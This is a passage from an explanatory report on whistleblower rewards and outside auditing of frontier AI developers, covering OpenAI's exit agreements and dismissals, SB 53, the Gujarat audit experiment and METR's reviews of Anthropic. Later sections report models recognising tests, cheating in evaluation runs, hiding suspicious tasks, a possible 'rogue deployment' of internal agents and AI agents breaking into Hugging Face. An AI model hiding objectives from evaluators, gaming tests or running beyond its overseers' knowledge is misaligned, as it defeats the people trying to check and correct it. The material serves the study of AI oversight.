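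Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where rewards had gone up. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, which suggests that it found more worth investigating. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in settlement each rose by about 3%. These effects are modest, but the rewards were already large before they changed. Introducing a reward where none exists could have a bigger effect.

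Dey and colleagues also studied what happened to up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. According to the lawsuits, the companies fired more than a third of them, harassed about 16% and threatened about 10%. Only 21% described no retaliation. These are the employees' own accounts, written for lawsuits from which they stood to gain. Among 89 people whose careers Dey and colleagues could follow online, the average whistleblower found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one.

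Whistleblowers' income was about $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues at the same companies, even ten years later. The expected reward for a suit was about $140,000, more than twenty years of that loss. That reward is far below the $46.7 million in the earlier study because it covers ordinary suits, including those that pay nothing. Dey and colleagues estimated income from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who earned much less but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing, so the true loss may be larger.

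Heemin Lee of Baruch College compared companies subject to different whistle-blower reward laws and concluded that such laws can help to deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*. Deterrence is difficult to measure because researchers see only the frauds that somebody detects. If a reward halves the number of frauds but doubles the chance of detecting each one, the number of detected frauds stays the same, so a count of lawsuits can't show how much fraud the reward prevented.

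The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended rewards to people who report violations of securities law, including accounting fraud. If a person's information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. A whistleblower only has to send the SEC a tip, not file a lawsuit. That makes reporting much cheaper, but it also makes it easier to submit worthless tips.

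### False reports and bypassed managers

Critics worry that rewards will attract people with weak or invented complaints. Suppose a regulator has time to investigate 100 tips a year and can't tell in advance which are good. If it receives 200 tips, 50 of them good, it will find about 25 real cases. If a reward brings in another 50 good tips and 750 bad ones, the regulator will find only about 10, even though it has twice as many good tips. In the SEC's 2024 financial year, just two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received. Those were presumably easier to set aside than a thousand plausible complaints from different people would be.

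Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, modelled this problem and compared programmes in which whistleblowers go to court with programmes in which they go to an agency. Going to court can filter out weak claims, since few people will pay a lawyer to argue a case they expect to lose. The extra suits that Dey and colleagues observed did not seem worse than the rest, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) concluded in an earlier draft of their paper that rewards had increased detection without increasing frivolous suits. Both findings come from court cases, so they are limited evidence about the quality of tips when sending one is free.

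Another objection is that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem within a week. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, recommended in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) that whistleblowers who do not first use their employer's reporting system should get at most 10% of the money recovered. It also recommended capping each award at $15 million, which it estimated would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years.

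Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before they sued. They could not see complaints that never became lawsuits, so rewards might still have changed how people use internal channels. In most of the lawsuits, the employees wrote that the company had ignored them, and only 6% described an internal investigation. Cases that companies handled well would be missing from these figures, because an employee whose company investigates promptly and fixes the problem has little reason to sue.

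Whether employees should have to report internally first depends on who would receive the report. A tester who thinks a colleague has miscalculated a figure should tell the team first. But if the executive responsible for a false statement also controls the internal investigation, requiring the tester to report internally gives that executive time to destroy evidence or find a reason to dismiss the tester.

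### OpenAI's exit agreements

Organisations can also use money to keep insiders silent. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to speak badly of the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later objected to the influence of its communications staff, refused to sign, though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity.

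An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects secrets, and a company could hardly work without one. A non-disparagement agreement can also stop a former employee from giving an unfavourable opinion based entirely on public information. If a safety researcher then leaves without criticising the company, outsiders can't tell whether the researcher was satisfied or stood to lose $2 million by speaking out. A clause that forbids people to mention the agreement, as OpenAI's did, keeps outsiders from knowing that the restriction exists.

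In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and asked companies to make four promises:

- not to use agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or to punish such criticism by taking away money that people have already earned;
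- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last promise is the most demanding for a company, since it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed. The signatories partly addressed this in the letter by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

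In July 2024 whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*, 2024). SEC rules forbid companies from using contracts to stop people reporting securities law violations to the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked OpenAI about the agreements on 1 August.

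His letter also raised OpenAI's safety testing. The company had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test its models carefully, but employees told the *Washington Post* that it had rushed safety tests to meet a May 2024 launch date for its model GPT-4o. Grassley (2024) quoted employees who admitted that the company had "squeezed" its safety procedures. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outsiders could read the promise and the published test results, but only an insider could have told them how little time the testers had.

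The same year, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a sympathetic summary of Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about poor security and shared it with the board after a serious incident, and that the company reprimanded him for this and then searched for a reason to dismiss him. If his account is right, going to the company's own board was enough to put his job at risk.

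### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 is the first American law with whistleblower rules written for frontier developers. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These include the loss of control over a model, or the theft of one, that results in injury. The definition covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not the press officer who drafts a false statement, the salesperson who repeats it or an outside contractor who notices the error.

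A covered employee may report either of two things, if they have reasonable cause to believe it:

- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- that the developer has broken the rules in SB 53, which include a ban on some false or misleading statements about such risks.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of several specified ways, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

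The employee may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss somebody. These protections do not cover an employee who goes to a journalist.

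Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. The company does not have to share a report with a director or senior officer who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill, which narrowed which employees qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The narrow definition matters less for reports of illegality, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities. An engineer on a product team who learned of a false statement that the law bans could probably rely on the older law, but would have much less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law. People outside the safety team may be the only ones who notice some of these dangers.

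### Proposals in Congress and protection in Europe

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed an amendment adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The protections were still only a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argued for strengthening them.

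The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and could report it inside or outside the company. Employers could not use agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. The version for the defence bill also covers contractors. The phrase "substantial and specific" already has a settled meaning, because federal employees have been able to report such dangers for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe.

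Even under a good law, an employee still has to prove why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either.

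The European Union adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019. It protects workers, contractors and former employees who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The directive encourages people to report internally first, but they may go directly to an authority. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who go to the press. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive does not require member states to pay rewards, and Dey and colleagues suggest that their results should inform whether states do so. The directive probably offers little help to safety staff who live and work in California.

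### What the companies promise

Company policies can go further than the law, if employees know about them and believe them. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only major developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. The institute's summer 2026 index graded nine companies on governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators behind that grade concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who reported problems.

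Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. The grades are only a rough guide to how safe it is for insiders to speak, because they also reflect each company's legal structure and each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently. The reviewers told the three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies.

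A policy's wording is not enough, as Meta's case shows. The reviewers criticised Meta for suppressing dissent, including by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An employee who reads a promise of protection and then sees Meta pursue a former colleague for criticising the company will probably give more weight to the colleague's treatment.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which worked with the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine OpenAI's records of the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

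OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls over 'abrupt' firing of OpenAI safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with the outside evaluators (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

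The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, they also denied telling a news site about problems with monitoring OpenAI's newest model. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

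The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, or it may have used a technical breach as an excuse. Disappearing messages fit both accounts, since people use them to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy. They also delete the record that might have cleared the researchers. An independent person whom both sides trust could examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion.

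Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees. If the company won't specify why it dismissed people who had worked with outside evaluators, their colleagues can't tell which conversations are safe. SB 53 would not protect an employee who gave a warning only to METR or Redwood, because the law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, according to The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026). They asked what the three fired researchers had shared and with whom, and wanted the company to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Citing the *New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during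 tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in August when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress about its security. If so, Congress learned of the warnings from insiders and reporters rather than from OpenAI's reply.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report something illegal. This works well for accounting fraud, which the law defines in detail, but less well for AI. A new danger may appear before any rule against it exists, and a company can mislead the public without breaking the law.

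| Law | What an insider may report | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | 15–30% of the money recovered |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Violations of securities law | 10–30% of the money collected |
| California's SB 53 | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | None |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law in many fields, including the AI Act | Not required |
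| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to health, safety or national security | None |

The imaginary system card claims that the model refuses the great majority of requests for help with cyberattacks, and leaves out the tester's finding. The False Claims Act would be relevant only if the company had used the claim to win government money, and Dodd-Frank only if the claim had deceived investors about something important to them.

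SB 53 covers the tester because her job is to assess risks. But she would need good reason to believe that the weakness could contribute to a disaster on the scale the law describes, or that the system card broke the ban on misleading statements about such disasters. A model that helps a patient attacker 30% of the time might be that dangerous, or it might only make small thefts easier. If she misjudges the scale, she may lose her job and have no protection. Under the federal bill, she would only need to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Neither measure would usually cover a report of an inflated score on an ordinary benchmark, because such a score endangers nobody.

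It is reasonable to argue that the law should protect only reports of illegal conduct. This gives employees and companies a fixed line, whereas safety researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, and a right to reveal anything that worries them could expose trade secrets over a matter of judgement. This objection to broader protection is much weaker when the report goes to a regulator that can keep it confidential. If the regulator investigates and finds the concern mistaken, the company has lost some time, but its trade secrets are still safe.

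A developer could also close much of the gap without waiting for Congress. It could write into its employment contracts that anyone may tell a named regulator about a safety statement they believe is misleading, even if the statement is legal, and that the company will never cancel equity in response. If the company punished an employee anyway, the employee could sue for breach of contract.

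## Auditors and evaluators: who chooses, pays and checks them

Laws that protect whistleblowers help only when an insider notices something wrong and decides to speak, whereas an auditor examines a company's claims whether or not anyone has complained. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and it wants a favourable report.

An auditor in this position can lose money by being honest. Suppose one client brings in $100,000 in profit every year indefinitely, which is worth $1 million today if the auditor discounts future money at 10% a year. A critical report with a 40% chance of losing the client then costs the auditor $400,000 on average. If being caught in a false report would cost the auditor $5 million in other business, softening the report is still more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 8%. The auditor has this incentive even if the company offers no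 bribe, and a reputation for leniency may also attract other clients.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test whether different arrangements would make auditors more honest (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the more polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit. Each factory hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers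 that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

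- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
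- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a re-check at each factory becomes a stronger threat when an auditor invents readings at more factories. If the re-checks are independent, an auditor who does this at five factories faces a 67% chance that at least one of them will be re-checked. At ten factories the chance is 89%.

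The colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories still under the old system, to measure how honest its auditors were. Auditors had recorded 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed a factory to be within the limit.

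The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing what the same firms did, not from attracting more honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because at factories whose waste water got no further treatment, one standard deviation of a common water pollution measure was almost seven times the legal limit. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of factories within legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the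 limit, so those slightly over it had less reason to clean up.

The pollution estimate is less secure than the honesty estimate. It partly reflects extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

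Nobody knows how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also probably depend on one another. Auditors who are paid a higher fee can keep the extra money without doing better work if nobody checks them. Even if the regulator checks their readings, a reputation for leniency still helps them win business as long as factories choose their own auditors.

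When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise under the old one. This comparison is between years, so something else could have changed at the same time. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the same extra money under each. But a government that copied only one of the changes could not count on an 80% improvement.

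The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate without any change in their training or character. So at least in measuring pollution, incentives can overcome most of the bias that some psychologists had argued auditors could not avoid by effort alone when they were deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Originally investors paid for the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. So for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors still paying Standard & Poor's.

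Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds where it could expect higher fees or where the borrower was weaker. An issuer's money should matter most in those cases, so a general change in the agency's methods is a less likely explanation.

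The comparison shows that ratings rose, but not that they became less accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues mention suggest bias. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found a wider gap when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

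### What an audit of an AI developer would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how outsiders could audit the most advanced AI companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, earlier wrote about credible signals of safety. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outside experts with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about how weak current practice is, including their own.

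The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as a model deleting important files or pursuing the wrong goal;
- failures of security, such as the theft of a model;
- harm that arises from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence.

Wider effects, such as economic upheaval or the gradual loss of human skills, fall outside the proposal.

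Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A company might have strong safeguards on its main product but weak ones on an internal model with more permissions. It might connect the product to a new tool the week after the audit, or protect its public service but leave the model's files exposed to thieves. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation can also give the same help piece by piece across several, as the imaginary company's tester found.

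How much an auditor can learn depends on access, which comes in several forms:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to a model and reads its answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it replies.
- White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour.
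- "Outside-the-box" access covers things other than the model's own workings, such as training data, test logs and internal documents.

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had only the black-box access that any customer could buy. Their assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and some lasted only days.

Companies have good reasons to protect the information they show auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, where a small "clean team" examines a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could also work on monitored computers at the developer's offices. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as a rational buyer does when a seller stays silent.

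### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who watches a company for years can offer more confidence than one who spends three weeks with a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The example of the imaginary developer whose system card left out that its model gave usable help with cyberattacks in 18 of 60 attempts shows what each level would add.

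Level 1 offers limited assurance about one system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model, can switch off its filters, reads a limited selection of internal papers and interviews key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor accepts the company's word for most other things. At the imaginary developer, a level 1 auditor might find the weakness by splitting up a task, but an auditor who didn't think of that wouldn't learn of it from a summary that said "minor issues, fixes under way".

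Level 2 takes months and gives moderate assurance. The auditor sees samples of testing logs, records of how managers decided to release models, and accounts of past incidents. It also repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, so an auditor who sampled the cyberattack test would find the 18 successes. A Level 2 audit would probably miss a secret model or a careful fraud, because the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying.

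At level 3, high assurance, a lead auditor stays for years and may examine any model, document or decision. Automatic monitoring tracks changes to the models. The auditor also checks how the company used its computing power, since a large secret training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Managers at the imaginary developer would find it very hard to hide the test, but a company could still deceive the auditor by compromising the monitoring.

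Level 4 aims to provide very high assurance even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal tampering and take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers would earn rewards for exposing undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

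| Level | Rough cost | When Brundage and colleagues thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

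They describe the costs as very uncertain estimates. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At these levels, developers will probably worry more about losing secrecy and risking a delayed release than about cost, since a $1 million audit costs little compared with a false claim that brings in $50 million.

Neither of the recommended levels can reliably detect deliberate deception. Financial auditors also have a poor record of detecting it, as in the frauds at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. A developer that planned to lie could accept a level 1 audit with little fear of being caught, and the resulting certificate would make its lie more believable. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level, so that readers know how much the audit could have missed.

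### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of a developer's risk reports come from METR, the non-profit testing organisation that compared companies' safety frameworks. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits.

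Anthropic wrote a similar report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared the full text and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk of the model's misconduct substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several steps in the argument were weak.

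One dispute concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company cited as evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants believed the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered differently, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR worried that this had put pressure on them. Anthropic disclosed the original answers in the system card, but the risk report alone gave a misleading impression of how united the staff were.

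METR also doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour would have caught serious problems, because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. In METR's own measurements, the model cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though METR had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. In the private conversations, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

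Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR disagreed slightly with one of the labels, and thought some information from one passage could safely have been published. None of the removed material greatly influenced its conclusions. Readers could not have checked any of this themselves, and they would have had little reason to believe it if only Anthropic had said it.

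METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the risk report. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. It published a review of each version, and METR (2026) recommends the first because it assesses the original report. If METR had published only the second review, the public would have seen the corrected report and a mild review without knowing how much had needed correcting.

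Anthropic could also remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. In the end METR reworded only one minor point. A veto is worrying because readers might see only favourable reviews, but METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have known if it had never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

The review does not state whether Anthropic paid for it. AI companies have given METR access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. Free use of a model has some value to an organisation that studies models, but it creates a weaker tie than a fee that the reviewer relies on to pay salaries.

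A harsher review by METR (2026), published in May, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the company's evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

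A company can therefore reach a true conclusion without having shown that it is true. An outsider who checked only whether the prediction was correct would have missed the problem, and the same method might fail with a more capable model.

METR's later and broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared, but had no editorial control (backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). They had much less power over this report than Anthropic had over the earlier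 review.

### What tests of behaviour can't prove

METR's worry that models recognise tests is part of a more general objection. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and policies now call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or would not escape human control. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

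They accept that testing works well for other claims. A tester who gets usable help with a cyberattack 18 times has proved that the model can give it, but a thousand refusals don't prove that it can't, because the tester may not have found the right approach. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, as METR thought Anthropic's claim about automated research was.

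Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies. For each, they compared the access that the accepted evidence seemed to require with the access that evaluators could normally get. In the seven cases they discuss most closely, the access evaluators could get was never enough for every claim. They put California's SB 53 among those with the widest gap, partly because legislators had dropped the outside safety assessment that an earlier bill included. The ratings rely on their reading of what each text implies, so other researchers might rate some of the texts differently.

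The objection is strongest against a model that hides perfectly. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass the tests 80% of the time, and an innocent model would always pass, a pass lowers the suspicion only to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

If a model with a hidden objective would pass only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. Tests of behaviour can provide evidence, but how much depends on how well the model can hide, which the evaluator doesn't know. METR was uncertain how well Opus 4.6 could hide. It saw the model misbehave in some tests, which suggests that the model did not hide everything. METR also gave weight to the absence of a major incident during weeks of public use, when the model had less reason to think it was being tested.

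Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. They suggest three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe is a simple statistical test that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, for instance those that accompany deception.
- In activation patching, researchers replace part of that activity with activity from another run and see whether the model's answer changes. This can reveal which internal processes cause a behaviour.
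- Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after a stage of training.

In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but if deception is rare, most flagged answers will still be honest. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would flag 95 of them and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. Researchers also train probes on examples of deception they already have, and a model's real hidden objective might look different. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

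Nearly all this work requires white-box access. Developers are reluctant to hand over their weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

### Audits inside secure hardware

Some researchers hope that special computer chips can give auditors this access without exposing the developer's secrets. The chips contain a secure enclave, a protected area that even the owner of the machine cannot read. An audit would work roughly like this:

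1. The developer loads an encrypted copy of its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted tests.
2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the model and of the testing program, which would change if anyone altered either.
3. The tests run inside the enclave, and only the results that both sides agreed to release come out.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the results to the fingerprints. This signed statement is called an attestation.

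The developer cannot train the model to answer the auditor's questions because it never sees them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The auditor could run probes in the same way. An inspector could later compare the audited model's fingerprint with that of the model customers use, making it harder for a developer to show auditors one model and sell another.

The technique is at an early stage. The organisation OpenMined has tried its software for such evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using enclaves in Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, by January 2026 these trials had involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

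Even a perfect enclave would prove only which tests ran on which model. If the auditor didn't think to test a cyberattack split into harmless-looking steps, the chip would still sign the incomplete result. That result wouldn't show whether the company had a second model on other machines, or why managers released the first. The method also relies on the chips, which a government with enough money might tamper with. Nor does an attestation stop a company from quoting selectively. The imaginary press officer could publish a signed record of 200 refusals and leave out the one of the 18 failures, unless the company had agreed to publish every result.

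### A few trusted readers or the whole public

Secure hardware and clean teams let a small group see what the public cannot. An alternative is to publish nearly everything, so that people nobody thought to invite can find problems, such as the fabricated mileages in the car insurance data.

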